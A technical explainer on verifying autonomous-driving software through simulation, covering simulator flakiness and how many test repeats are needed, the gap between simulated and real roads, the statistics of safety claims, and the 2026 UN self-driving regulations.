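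For *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021), Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues repeated scenes with cars and pedestrians in the Carla simulator. Positions differed from the average run by up to 59 centimetres. They considered one centimetre acceptable, and Carla stayed within that only if the computer used no more than 75% of its capacity and the run stopped at the first collision. Carla runs on a game engine, which divides work among processor cores for speed, so tasks may finish in a different order each time. A deviation of 59 centimetres can cause a collision when two cars would otherwise barely miss each other, though it makes no difference when they are 100 metres apart.

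Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran random tests ten times each in five set-ups to find out how often verdicts change. When the oracle checked the distance to other vehicles, 4% to 6% of tests in Carla passed in some runs and failed in others, compared with 74% in BeamNG, another simulator. The rate also depended on the type of check. With Transfuser in Carla, 40% of tests changed their verdict on staying in lane.

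Many testers throw flaky tests away. This looks like a mistake, because these tests can reveal near misses that sometimes become crashes, which testers want to find. Amini and colleagues watched recordings of 40 flaky tests, and only one showed something physically impossible, when the streets vanished and left the car in mid-air. The others showed unstable driving or ordinary differences, such as a car that hit another in some runs and just missed it in others.

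In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin found a higher rate in Carla. They ran 220 benchmark scenarios ten times each with a neural autopilot, and 96 of them (43.6%) gave varying results. Their definition of flaky is broad, since it includes scenarios that fail every time but with a varying number of violations. In 217 scenarios, the runs had already diverged by the third set of sensor readings, so the cause is probably how Carla sets up the scene. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator that they tested with a different autopilot, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave varying results.

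These percentages don't apply directly to the 2024 tests of Apollo and the other autopilots. Li and colleagues tested three of the autopilots in the same version of Carla, but with fewer vehicles, no camera images and the precautions against randomness described earlier.

Short tests may also be less flaky. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) cut failing tests down to the part that caused the failure, and the shortened tests often reproduced it more reliably than the originals. They worked with a lift controller and a small mobile robot, not cars, but the result is encouraging for splitting long drives into short scenarios.

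### How many repeats a tester needs

The number depends on how rare a failure the tester wants to catch. The exact form of the rule of three, applied to repeated runs of a single test, gives these limits at 95% confidence:

| Clean runs of the same test | Failure rate that the runs rule out |
|---|---|
| 3 | Above 63% |
| 5 | Above 45% |
| 10 | Above 26% |
| 29 | Above 10% |

Li and colleagues used five repeats for the end-to-end autopilots. That is enough to catch a failure that occurs in about half the runs, but it can easily miss one that occurs in a fifth of them. Close to the limit, ten repeats is a sensible minimum, and both studies of flaky tests used that number. If a crash in one run out of ten would matter, the tester needs about 30 repeats. Repeating a test adds nothing in a simulator that reproduces runs exactly, which the tester can check by comparing the complete logs of a few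 repeated runs.

Repeating each run also makes false breaches of rationality less likely. Suppose an autopilot handles all 81 cases of a grid correctly, but noise makes each run fail 2% of the time. With one run per case, the tester should expect one or two failures scattered among the easy cases, much like the breaches in the table of autopilots. If the tester counts a breach only when at least three of five runs fail, the chance of a false breach falls below one in 10,000 per case. But this rule also hides real faults that are intermittent, so the tester still needs to check the failed runs.

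Repeating every test takes a lot of computation, but testers can reduce the number of repeats. Amini and colleagues trained a program to predict from a single run whether a test is flaky, meaning that its results vary between runs. In three set-ups, the program scored between 82% and 96% on a measure that combines missed flaky tests with false alarms. The tester can then repeat only the tests it flags. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes another approach, which runs each test in two simulators and gives more weight to results on which they agree. Agreement makes a result more credible, but when the simulators disagree, the tester still has to find out which one was wrong.

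### Sampling around the limit

If an autopilot is neither rational nor determinate, the tester has to map the conditions under which it goes ahead and those under which it fails. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) do this in *Beyond Infraction Scores* with *failure-boundary profiles*. They change one measured quantity step by step, such as the space between two parked cars, and keep the rest of the scene fixed. At each step they run the autopilot several times and record two rates. *Commitment* is how often it tries to pass, and *competence* is how often it passes without touching anything. They then fit an S-shaped curve to each rate and report the value of the changed quantity at which the curve crosses one half, with an interval that allows for variation between runs.

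The parked-car tests covered 12 widths, from 3.64 metres down to a closed road, with three runs at each. A driver with hand-written rules tried to pass only at widths where it could, which were about 3.14 metres and above. TFv6, a neural autopilot, was nearly as consistent, trying to pass from 2.82 metres and passing cleanly from 2.84. BridgeDrive, also neural, drove on at every width, including the closed road, but passed cleanly only from about 2.90 metres.

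Other profiles had no clear boundary. When a vending machine and two waste bins stood beside or partly in the lane, TFv6 did not pass them in 20 of 36 runs. Those runs included some where nothing stuck out into the lane, yet it passed cleanly every time the objects reached furthest in. In left turns across oncoming traffic, it collided at both easy and hard gaps. On one set of these tests, the estimated competence boundary was 2.87 seconds, with an interval from 1.54 to 6.61.

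That interval shows a weakness in the method. Fitting an S-shaped curve means assuming that the autopilot does better as the task gets easier, which is close to assuming rationality. When that assumption is wrong, a single boundary means little, and the tester has to look at the results for every step. One half is also convenient for comparing autopilots but isn't a safety threshold, since an autopilot that crashes in 40% of runs counts as "competent".

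For a merge, the tester could combine this with the calculated limit as follows:

1. Place the front vehicle far beyond the merge and vary the arriving vehicle's distance from 0 to 320 metres. Don't stop at the first safe merge.
2. Choose steps no wider than the narrowest fault worth finding. Apollo crashed at 90 metres but not at 85 or 95, so ten-metre steps could have missed it. Five-metre steps give 65 distances, or 650 runs with ten repeats each.
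3. Repeat the sweep with the front vehicle closer, including at its calculated limit. Apollo's crashes at 90 metres disappeared when the front vehicle was 40 metres beyond the merge.
4. Wherever the outcome changes, halve the steps and add repeats.
5. Pick a few states from successful runs and start new runs from them, as in the test that made Carla's autopilot crash.

The tester can still use the calculated limit to judge each run, but can no longer justify extrapolating from it. A full grid of both distances in five-metre steps would need 42,250 runs for each starting speed, so most combinations will remain untested. Bulat and colleagues needed about 220 hours on one graphics processor to run seven driving agents, even with only three runs for most steps.

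Testers also have to repeat the sweep for new versions. Bulat and colleagues applied their method to a warehouse robot before and after further training. On gaps it had not trained on, the original robot stopped in all 15 attempts at blocked gaps but passed cleanly in only 11 of 35 attempts at passable ones. After its whole network was retrained, it passed cleanly in all 35 attempts at passable gaps but drove into the obstacle in all 15 attempts at blocked ones. A tester who repeated only the earlier failures would have missed these collisions.

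### Should developers build autopilots to be testable?

Li and colleagues think better testing alone can't solve this problem. They want developers to design autopilots to be rational and determinate from the start, and call this the only realistic way to guarantee reliability, by which they mean about one failure in 100 million hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that through driving alone would take 300 million hours without a failure.

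Determinacy is easier to build in than rationality. The autopilot has to calculate each new speed from the current state by one fixed rule, which still allows gradual braking if the state includes the current deceleration. For a merge, a developer can also write a rational rule: go whenever both distances exceed their calculated limits, otherwise wait. But Li and colleagues find it difficult to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality in an end-to-end system, which learns to make decisions through training.

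The argument for learned drivers is that fixed rules fail in situations their designers didn't foresee. In Bulat and colleagues' tests, the rule-based driver hit a vending machine at the edge of the lane in all 36 runs, although there was always room to pass. HiP-AD, a neural autopilot, passed it cleanly in 20 of 36 runs.

The result was reversed in oncoming traffic, where the rule-based driver waited at 13 of 29 gaps that were too short, TFv6 at 6, BridgeDrive at 3 and the other learned drivers at none. The rule-based driver received exact data about the other vehicles, while most of the learned ones had to rely on sensors, so this doesn't prove that rules are better at judging gaps. But whether a gap is long enough can be calculated, so there is little reason to leave that decision entirely to a neural network.

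Road records such as Waymo's depend on neither property, since they count what happened in real traffic and involve no inference from one case to another. "The only realistic way" is therefore too strong, at least for a company that already has a large fleet. For a new autopilot, a reasonable compromise is to let a learned driver propose the manoeuvre and have a simple rule block it when the gap is below the limit. Adding a safety module isn't enough by itself, since InterFuser has one and still breached rationality. A rule that blocks bad gaps also can't make the vehicle finish a manoeuvre it has started, which was Apollo's problem at yield signs.

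## How far simulated results hold on real roads

A rule that blocks gaps below a calculated limit is only as reliable as the braking and acceleration figures used to calculate that limit. In Li and colleagues' tests, those figures describe simulated cars. A real car may need more distance to stop, detect the other vehicle later, or meet a driver who reacts differently from the simulated one.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) names two ways the reality gap can make a test result wrong. *False confidence* means that an autopilot passes in simulation but fails in reality, so a faulty vehicle can end up in traffic. A *false alarm* is a simulated failure that would not happen on the road, and it wastes developers' time.

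### Four sources of error

Sensing is the first thing to check, because simulated sensor data are often cleaner than real data. Suppose low sun hides an approaching car from the real camera for one second, during which the car travels 22 metres at 80 km/h. A simulator without glare shows the car throughout, so the autopilot waits and passes a test that it would fail in low sun. Conversely, a neural network may steer off a simulated road that it would follow easily in reality if the rendered images look unlike the photographs it learned from.

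Errors in vehicle dynamics affect how the car responds to its brakes, throttle and steering. If the simulated brakes are too strong, as they are to an extreme degree in LGSVL, a car that would overrun the yield line on a real road stops in front of it in simulation. If they are too weak, the autopilot fails a test that the real car would pass.

Other road users may also behave differently than they do in simulation. In Li and colleagues' merging tests with Apollo, a second copy of Apollo drives the arriving vehicle and needs 59.5 metres to stop from 80 km/h. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 74.5 metres, so a merge that is safe in simulation could end in a crash on a real road. But many drivers slow down as soon as they see a car pulling out, so a crash with a simulated car that never slows down may be a false alarm.

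The mix of simulated situations can be unrealistic even if each one is plausible. The DeepScenario dataset, whose crashes Song and colleagues compared with real ones, contains 1,050 collisions in 33,530 simulated scenarios, or about 3%. This rate can't be used to estimate how often Apollo would crash on a real road, because the conditions occur in different proportions from those in real crashes.

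A real car keeps moving while its computer works. At 15 m/s, it travels three metres during a 0.2-second delay. A simulator that stops its clock until the autopilot has finished each calculation removes this delay from the test, so an autopilot that is too slow for the road can pass. If the clock keeps running and the test computer is slower than the one in the car, commands arrive late and a sound autopilot can fail.

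None of this is the same as flakiness. A simulator can give identical results every time and be wrong every time.

### What a 10% error does at the limit

The 103.3-metre limit for the merge at 15 m/s is the sum of the 59.5 metres the arriving vehicle needs to brake and the 43.8 metres it covers while the ego vehicle drives to the merging point.

Now suppose that stopping from 80 km/h really takes 10% longer, perhaps because the road is damp. The braking distance rises to 65.5 metres. With the other values unchanged, the safe gap becomes

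65.5 + 43.8 = 109.3 m.

In simulation, an arriving vehicle at 106 metres is on the safe side of the limit. In reality, it has 62.2 metres left when the ego vehicle reaches the merging point, 3.3 metres less than it needs to stop. The ego vehicle will normally have driven on, so this need not cause a crash. But if the ego vehicle stops at the merging point, as Autoware sometimes did, the arriving vehicle can't stop in time.

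The same error in the ego vehicle's own brakes has a more direct effect. The test starts the ego vehicle 31.7 metres from the merging point, exactly its simulated stopping distance from 15 m/s. If its real stopping distance is 34.9 metres, it stops 3.2 metres past the merging point, in the path of the arriving vehicle. The oracle reports "caution, safe" for a manoeuvre that would block the main road or cause a collision.

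Such errors hardly matter well away from the limit. An arriving vehicle at 200 metres still has 156 metres to stop when the ego vehicle reaches the merging point, so it could stop in time even if its braking distance were 2.6 times as long as predicted. Verdicts are most sensitive to modelling errors near the critical configuration, where Li and colleagues put most of their tests.

At a yield-sign crossing, the limit depends on acceleration rather than on the arriving vehicle's brakes. If Apollo, starting at 10 m/s, takes 10% longer than predicted to clear the junction, the safe gap rises from 73.9 to 81.3 metres.

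A tester can allow for this by calculating the limit for a range of values. If the arriving vehicle's braking distance could be 10% longer or shorter, the merging limit is between 97 and 109 metres, and the tester can't tell from simulation alone whether a gap in that range is safe. Gaps in that range are good cases to try on a test track.

Checking on a track for a fault that occurs only in a narrow range of conditions takes more than one run. Apollo's merging fault at 90 metres might appear at 94 metres in a real car with slightly weaker acceleration, so a single track test at 90 metres could miss it.

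### Taking simulated failures to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) made an early attempt to measure the gap between simulated and real results with a full-size car. They built a detailed digital copy of part of a test site in Concord, California, and simulated a car turning right while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. In 2% of the 1,294 simulated cases, the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which the researchers classed as unsafe.

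Fremont and colleagues then picked seven cases, two unsafe and five safe, and ran them 23 times at the real site. A Lincoln sedan running Apollo 3.5 made the turn while a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 runs | 3 runs |
| Safe | 1 run | 14 runs |

The simulation was useful for choosing track tests. Five of eight runs of the "unsafe" cases were unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. But all eight runs came from only two cases. The passes are also weaker evidence than they look, because with one unsafe run in 15, the true unsafe rate could be as high as 28% at 95% confidence, even if the runs were independent.

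Simulation and track tests agreed less closely on distances than on verdicts. In the one "safe" case that went wrong, the car came within 1.94 metres of the dummy, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation. In another case, the minimum distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres across five track runs.

Some of this variation came from the track equipment. The dummy's motor couldn't start automatically after a set delay, so someone watched a countdown and pressed the button. To separate these timing errors from the simulator's errors, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs again, five times each, using the actual timings from the track. On a scale where a path that is one metre off or one second late scores 1, the worst deviation between the real and simulated paths averaged 5 to 11. The repeated simulations differed from each other by 1 to 4.

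The researchers listed several possible causes of the differences between simulated and real driving, including errors in the car's starting position, incomplete physics, artificial sensor data and different computers. For instance, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not correctly model driving slightly uphill. They concluded that the simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

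Track tests are also slow. Eight people needed half a day to set up this one scenario, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes. A tester can repeat a few dozen simulated runs on a track, but not the 14,506 tests that Li and colleagues ran in 2024.

### One small car, four kinds of test

Track replays show that simulation and reality differ, but they don't easily show which part of the simulation is to blame. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, approached this by replacing the simulated parts one at a time. They used a small model car with a camera and a depth sensor, which drove around indoor tracks and had to avoid obstacles. They tested it in four ways:

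- *Software only.* The car, the track and the sensor data are all simulated.
- *Vehicle in the loop.* The real car moves, but the autopilot receives simulated sensor data. Infrared cameras track the car so that the simulator can show the view from its current position.
- *Mixed reality.* The real car moves and uses its real sensors, and a program inserts virtual obstacles into the sensor data.
- *Real driving.* Nothing is simulated.

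The tests used two autopilots. One was an end-to-end network, trained on 50 laps of real driving, that steered from camera images. The other was a modular system that found obstacles with the depth sensor and planned a path around them. On the hard track, one obstacle stood in a bend and another just after it. The unfamiliar room had a different track and background from the room where the network was trained.

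The table gives the number of runs in which the car hit an obstacle or left the track.

| Autopilot and track | Real driving | Software only | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy track | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard track | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy track | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
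| Modular, hard track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

Software-only tests were misleading in three of the six rows, once through false alarms and twice through false confidence. The end-to-end autopilot produced both kinds of error. In the first room it failed only in simulation, and in the second it failed only in reality, probably because the simulator didn't reproduce how different the new room looked to the camera. Testers therefore can't correct for the difference between simulation and reality by always making the pass mark stricter.

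On the hard track, the end-to-end autopilot failed every run in simulation and every vehicle-in-the-loop run, in which a real vehicle drove using simulated images. It succeeded when it was given real images. This suggests that realistic images matter more than realistic physics for testing a camera-based autopilot, at least at walking pace.

The simulator's physics was quite inaccurate, though. The simulated car stopped in about 12% less distance than the real one, the same size of error as in the merging example. Its turning radius was 45% too small in left turns and 14% too small in right turns. The researchers suspect that the simulator's settings were based on right turns.

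Mixed reality matched the real outcome in every row, but it needs a real car, a tracking system and real time. It also creates small errors. In the camera image, a virtual obstacle straight ahead at 40 centimetres lined up well with a real one, but the match was much worse for two obstacles side by side at 160 centimetres. In a full-size merging test, the virtual car would have to appear about 100 metres away and to one side.

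The evidence is limited because the tests had few runs and used a model car indoors rather than a car on a road. Eight simulated runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 30%, so the difference between zero and four failures in eight runs could partly be chance. The researchers expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, but to a different degree.

### What perfect object positions leave out

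The modular autopilot failed four times on the hard track because obstacle information reached its planner too late, not because of a fault in the planner. When the researchers gave the planner the obstacles' true positions instead of the depth sensor's detections, the real car completed all eight runs. The simulated path also matched the real one much more closely, with the deviation falling from 1.37 to 0.25 metres.

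Li and colleagues' 2024 tests gave Apollo, Autoware and the other two autopilots perfect positions in the same way. Such a test can't show whether the autopilot

- detects the arriving car soon enough, or at all;
- misjudges its distance or speed;
- brakes for something that isn't there;
- keeps changing its plan because an object flickers in and out of view.

It also can't show whether the planner leaves enough margin for ordinary measurement errors.

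Perception is not always the main problem. Fremont and colleagues traced six unsafe track runs to their probable causes and blamed perception for only one, the collision with the pedestrian dummy. Apollo had failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four of the other runs, Apollo kept switching between letting the pedestrian cross and driving on. In the last, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

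The 2025 tests of end-to-end autopilots included perception, but only of images that Carla rendered. In the model-car experiment, rendered images produced both false alarms and false confidence.

### What 235 studies measured

The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues shows how rarely researchers follow an error all the way to a verdict. They searched 4,195 publications and found 235 studies that measure the reality gap or try to reduce it. They sorted the measures in these studies into four families:

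| What the study measured | Example | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data and perception | Similarity of real and simulated images | 107 |
| Driving behaviour | Distance between real and simulated paths | 96 |
| Vehicle dynamics | Acceleration or braking | 37 |
| Safety outcomes | Collision rate | 34 |

Only 61 studies reported measures from at least two families. Nine of those used at least three families, including three studies that used all four. These totals imply that 140 studies used a single family and 34 used none.

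A simulation error affects a test in stages. A blurred image may delay detection, late detection may delay braking, and late braking may cause a crash, but the effect can stop at any stage. More realistic images may therefore leave the driving unchanged, while a tiny delay can change the test result if the car is almost too close to stop. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by measuring only the images.

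Even the 61 studies may not have traced such a chain, since a paper can report both image quality and collision rates without connecting them. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many of the studies connected the two. They want researchers to run the same tests in simulation and in reality and publish the results for all four combinations of pass and fail, as in the table of Fremont and colleagues' results above.

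The review covers peer-reviewed papers since 2018 and leaves out industrial reports. It is good evidence about academic research, but companies may have made such comparisons without publishing them in journals.

### Rebuilding a street from a recorded drive

Since rendered images cause so much trouble, many researchers now build simulators from recordings of real streets. One example from 2026 is Cam2Sim, which Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cam2Sim*, designed to turn a recorded drive into a test that runs in Carla:

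1. The program takes the camera images from the drive and the position of the camera for each image.
2. It detects parked cars in the images and works out where they stood. A user can correct mistakes by hand.
3. It downloads the street layout from OpenStreetMap and converts it into a map for Carla.
4. It builds a visual model of the street by *Gaussian splatting*. This technique represents a scene as a huge number of soft, coloured blobs in space and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images.
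5. During a test, Carla calculates how the car moves, and the visual model supplies the image that the camera would see from each new position.

The last step distinguishes this from replaying a video, because if the autopilot steers left, the next image shows the street from farther left.

Jannussi and colleagues tested Cam2Sim on a 450-metre residential street in Munich with three bends and parked cars. A neural network steered a converted Volkswagen at a fixed 20 km/h and completed the street in all three real runs. In Carla with ordinary graphics, the network failed all three runs after about a fifth of the route, but with the reconstructed images it completed all three.

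The reconstruction removed a false alarm, but the simulated car did not drive as the real one had. It was outside the intended driving corridor for 67.3% of its path. On those stretches it was outside by half a metre on average, which can decide whether a car touches a parked van. At their farthest, the real and simulated paths were about 2.2 metres apart. The real car also never failed, so the experiment can't show whether Cam2Sim would reveal a failure that ordinary graphics miss.

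Cam2Sim narrows the sensing gap for one street on one day. The dynamics still come from Carla, and the only other vehicles are parked. To test merging, a tester would have to add moving cars, which are hard to show from angles the camera didn't record. If the camera followed a car down the street, it recorded the car's back but not its front, so the model has little data on how the car should look when the tester turns it around.

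Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026), in *CriticalScenes*, faced this problem when turning ordinary recorded drives into near-collisions. They put a reconstructed car on a collision course with the ego vehicle, but only if the recording shows that car from suitable directions. A second network then repairs flaws in the images, and a detection program checks that the car is still recognisable. People look through the remaining images and remove the worst. The inserted cars were detectable more than 95% of the time in unobstructed views from 5 to 35 metres away, but an arriving car in a merging test may be three times as far away.

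Theocharous and colleagues used these scenes to train two autopilots. The collision rate of one, SparseDrive, fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. But they measured this in another simulator built from recordings, so the result doesn't show how much safer SparseDrive would be on a road. The other autopilot, UniAD, became much better at predicting safe paths for recorded scenes. It improved only modestly when it had to drive, so agreement with recordings is a poor substitute for a test in which the autopilot's actions affect what happens next.

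### Simulators that generate the world

A *world model* is a neural network trained on many recorded drives to predict what the sensors will show next, given what they have just shown and what the ego vehicle does. The simulator generates a drive step by step, without a fixed scene, by feeding each prediction back into the network along with the autopilot's latest action.

This can narrow the sensing gap without a separate recording of every street, and it can produce events that nobody has recorded. It can also make other drivers react realistically, if the network has learned how they behave. But the network may generate a car that should not be there, drop one that passes behind a lorry, or produce inconsistent views for two cameras. Theocharous and colleagues also point out that it remains difficult to control the position and timing of individual vehicles precisely. That is a serious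 drawback for a critical-configuration test, because the tester needs a car at 103.3 metres and 80 km/h, and the oracle needs its exact position throughout the run.

Checking a world model against recordings covers only what the recorded car did. Suppose the recorded driver went through a junction without slowing down, but the autopilot brakes hard in simulation. The model then has to predict how the car behind responds, and the recording doesn't show how it would have responded to hard braking.

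Waymo has announced a world model that generates data for several kinds of sensor. Lambertenghi and colleagues see this as a reason to test such models on views that no car recorded, on the reactions of other road users, and on consistency over time and between sensors. A tester would also need to know how often test results from the model match those of real runs, especially in near misses, and realistic examples alone aren't enough to show this.

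General Motors plans to launch a system in 2028 that lets drivers look away from the road, so it is using simulation to study how quickly they can take over again. *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* (St. John and Householder, 2026) describes tests in which hundreds of volunteers have sat in real cars surrounded by a 360-degree simulated world. The volunteers play the phone game Candy Crush until the car alerts them, while researchers track their eyes and heart rate and measure how many seconds they need to regain full control.

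These sessions test the driver and the warning more than the autopilot's decisions, and they have their own reality gap because volunteers know they can't be hurt. The article gives no figures comparing takeover times in the simulator with those on real roads.

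## What simulation evidence can support in a safety claim

Even if a simulator matched the road exactly, its results would support some safety claims much better than others. A single simulated run can show that an autopilot has a defect. To show that the autopilot is safer than a human driver, a company also has to know how often each kind of hazard occurs in real traffic, which it can't learn from simulated drives.

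### Four claims, from weakest to strongest

| Claim | Evidence needed | What simulation can supply |
|---|---|---|
| The autopilot has a defect | One repeatable failure in a realistic test case, and a check that the test set-up didn't cause it | Nearly all of it |
| It handles this class of situation | Clean runs over the whole range of speeds, distances and conditions, and some track tests | Most of it, within the simulator's accuracy |
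| Its failure rate is below a given figure | Failure rates for all classes, how often each class occurs, and a limit for situations nobody listed | The failure rates, if the runs represent real traffic |
| It is safer than human drivers | The autopilot's failure rate or a long road record, and human figures for the same roads and kinds of crash | Little by itself |

The eight crashes in Apollo's merging tests establish a defect, but the 994 clean runs don't show that Apollo handles merges, because a slightly coarser grid would have missed the crashes.

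Betschinske and colleagues call the risk in a single scenario *microscopic* and the average risk to society, such as the rate of fatal crashes, *macroscopic*. Critical-configuration tests measure microscopic risk, but a regulator deciding whether to allow 10,000 driverless cars on the road also needs to know the macroscopic risk.

### From manoeuvres to a rate per kilometre

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, calculate an autopilot's overall probability of failure by adding up classes of scenario. For each class, they multiply its share of real traffic by the probability that the autopilot fails in it. To get a rate per million kilometres, replace the share with the *exposure* e, the number of times the vehicle meets that class in a million kilometres:

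failure rate = e₁p₁ + e₂p₂ + … + eₙpₙ + u.

Here p is the probability of failure in one manoeuvre of that class. Zhao and colleagues assume that the classes cover everything the vehicle can meet. The extra term u accounts for failures in situations that nobody listed.

Suppose a vehicle performs 170,000 manoeuvres per million kilometres, divided among the classes as in the table. These exposure figures are invented. If the tester runs each class 30,000 times without a failure, then by the rule of three the failure probability p for each class is below 3/30,000, or one in 10,000, at 95% confidence.

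| Manoeuvre | Times per million km | Failures per million km that the tests still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 100,000 | 10 |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 40,000 | 4 |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 20,000 | 2 |
| Merge at a yield sign | 10,000 | 1 |
| Total | 170,000 | 17 |

After 120,000 flawless runs, the autopilot could still fail 17 times per million kilometres. To lower that to one failure per million kilometres, the tester has to show that the failure probability p for each class is below 1/170,000. That takes 3 × 170,000 = 510,000 flawless runs per class, or about two million in all. At ten seconds per run, a hundred computers could finish them in less than two and a half days.

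Computing time is therefore not the main obstacle. The runs must also be *representative*, meaning that speeds, gaps, weather and other drivers' behaviour occur as often as they do in real traffic. Suppose all 30,000 simulated merges take place on dry roads, but one in ten real merges is on a wet road, where the autopilot fails 1% of the time. Wet merges then cause 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10 failures per million kilometres, ten times the limit in the table for all merges.

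Four limits at 95% confidence may give only 80% confidence in their total, because the chances of error can add up. A simple, cautious correction is to calculate each limit at 98.75% confidence, which replaces the 3 in the rule of three with about 4.4. After 30,000 runs per class, this raises the limit on the total from 17 to 25 failures per million kilometres. Lowering that limit to one then takes 745,000 runs per class.

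A tester who only needs the total can avoid this correction by running each manoeuvre in proportion to how often it occurs in everyday driving. The runs then form a single sample, and 510,000 clean runs are enough for all four classes together: 300,000 lane changes, 120,000 crossings at traffic lights, 60,000 crossings at yield signs and 30,000 merges. A car would perform that many manoeuvres in three million kilometres, the distance the rule of three would require on the road. Splitting a drive avoids simulating the uneventful kilometres between manoeuvres, but it doesn't reduce the number of manoeuvres needed to establish a rate.

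### Why limit cases give no rate

Critical-configuration tests are deliberately unrepresentative, so their results alone can't establish a crash rate. If one merge in 1,000 meets the conditions of Apollo's crashes at 90 metres, the fault causes ten crashes per million kilometres at the exposure in the table. If one in 100,000 does, the fault causes 0.1 crashes per million kilometres, but the test result is the same. Importance sampling can recover a rate from hard cases only because the tester knows how rare each case is.

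Zhao and colleagues point out that a tester can reach 100% coverage by some criterion and still not know how much risk remains. Fixing many faults may not reduce that risk much. They cite a 1980 study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

Zhao and colleagues also show that neither scenario-based testing nor random driving is always better at making a vehicle safer. Suppose a tester has 10,000 runs and 100 classes of scenario, and the autopilot fails in 1% of the runs in one class. Dividing the runs equally puts 100 in that class, which gives a 63% chance of finding the fault. If the class makes up only 0.1% of traffic, a random sample of traffic contains about ten such runs and has about a 10% chance of finding the fault. But if the class makes up 10% of traffic, the random sample contains about 1,000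 such runs and will almost certainly find it. The fault would also cause a hundred times as many failures on the road as it would if the class made up 0.1% of traffic.

Without exposures, testers can still compare autopilots instead of estimating a crash rate. In *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) measure what share of all possible scenarios is risky for a given vehicle. They argue that, for vehicles with strong safety performance, ranking by this share gives about the same order as ranking by crash rate. A company could use the ranking to choose between two versions of its software, but it couldn't use the share to work out how many crashes to expect in a year.

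### What more runs can't fix

Extra simulated runs reduce the uncertainty about how the autopilot performs in the simulator, but not the difference between the simulator and the road. Zhao and colleagues propose checking that difference by estimating the same failure rate from real and simulated runs. The simulator passes if the two estimates differ by less than a chosen tolerance, at a chosen level of confidence.

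In a made-up example, "failure" means a near miss. A car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The tester wants to be 95% confident that the two estimates are within two percentage points of each other. The calculation gives only 83% confidence, so the simulator fails the test. After improvements, it produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%) and just passes.

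The tester then runs the improved simulator 50,000 times and gets a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This interval applies only to the simulator's rate. With a tolerance of two percentage points between the simulated and real rates, the real rate could be anywhere from about 0.8% to 4.8%.

For crashes, the tolerance has to be far smaller. At 170,000 manoeuvres per million kilometres, a simulator that misses one fatal crash in every ten million manoeuvres misses 0.017 fatal crashes per million kilometres, two and a half times the rate of road deaths among American drivers in 2013. A few hundred real runs can't reveal such an error, because they will almost certainly include no fatal crash. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can pass a bad simulator when failures are rare, and say that trust in a simulator must also depend on the quality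 of its physical models and development.

Simulating listed situations does not reduce u, the rate of failures in unlisted ones. The international standard ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise even when nothing in the vehicle is broken, requires manufacturers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. According to Betschinske and colleagues, the standard recommends exploratory driving on real roads and long-term fleet testing. Guidance from the University of York concludes that some tests with real vehicles will always be needed, because simulation is less suited to unknown triggers than to known ones.

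The rule of three also applies to u. A fleet of 100 cars that each drive 300 kilometres a day would need 100 days without such a failure to show that u is below one per million kilometres. The same fleet would need decades to show that u is below a limit near the human death rate.

### What approval now requires

New international rules ask for several kinds of evidence. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards, known as WP.29, voted for two nearly identical sets of rules for vehicles that drive themselves without constant human supervision:

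- *UN Regulation No. 185* belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and Britain. A vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks.
- *Global Technical Regulation No. 26* belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a template, and each country decides how far to adopt it.

More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted on Regulation 185, all in favour, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The regulation is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives the parties six months to object. If no more than a fifth of them do, it will take effect at the end of January 2027.

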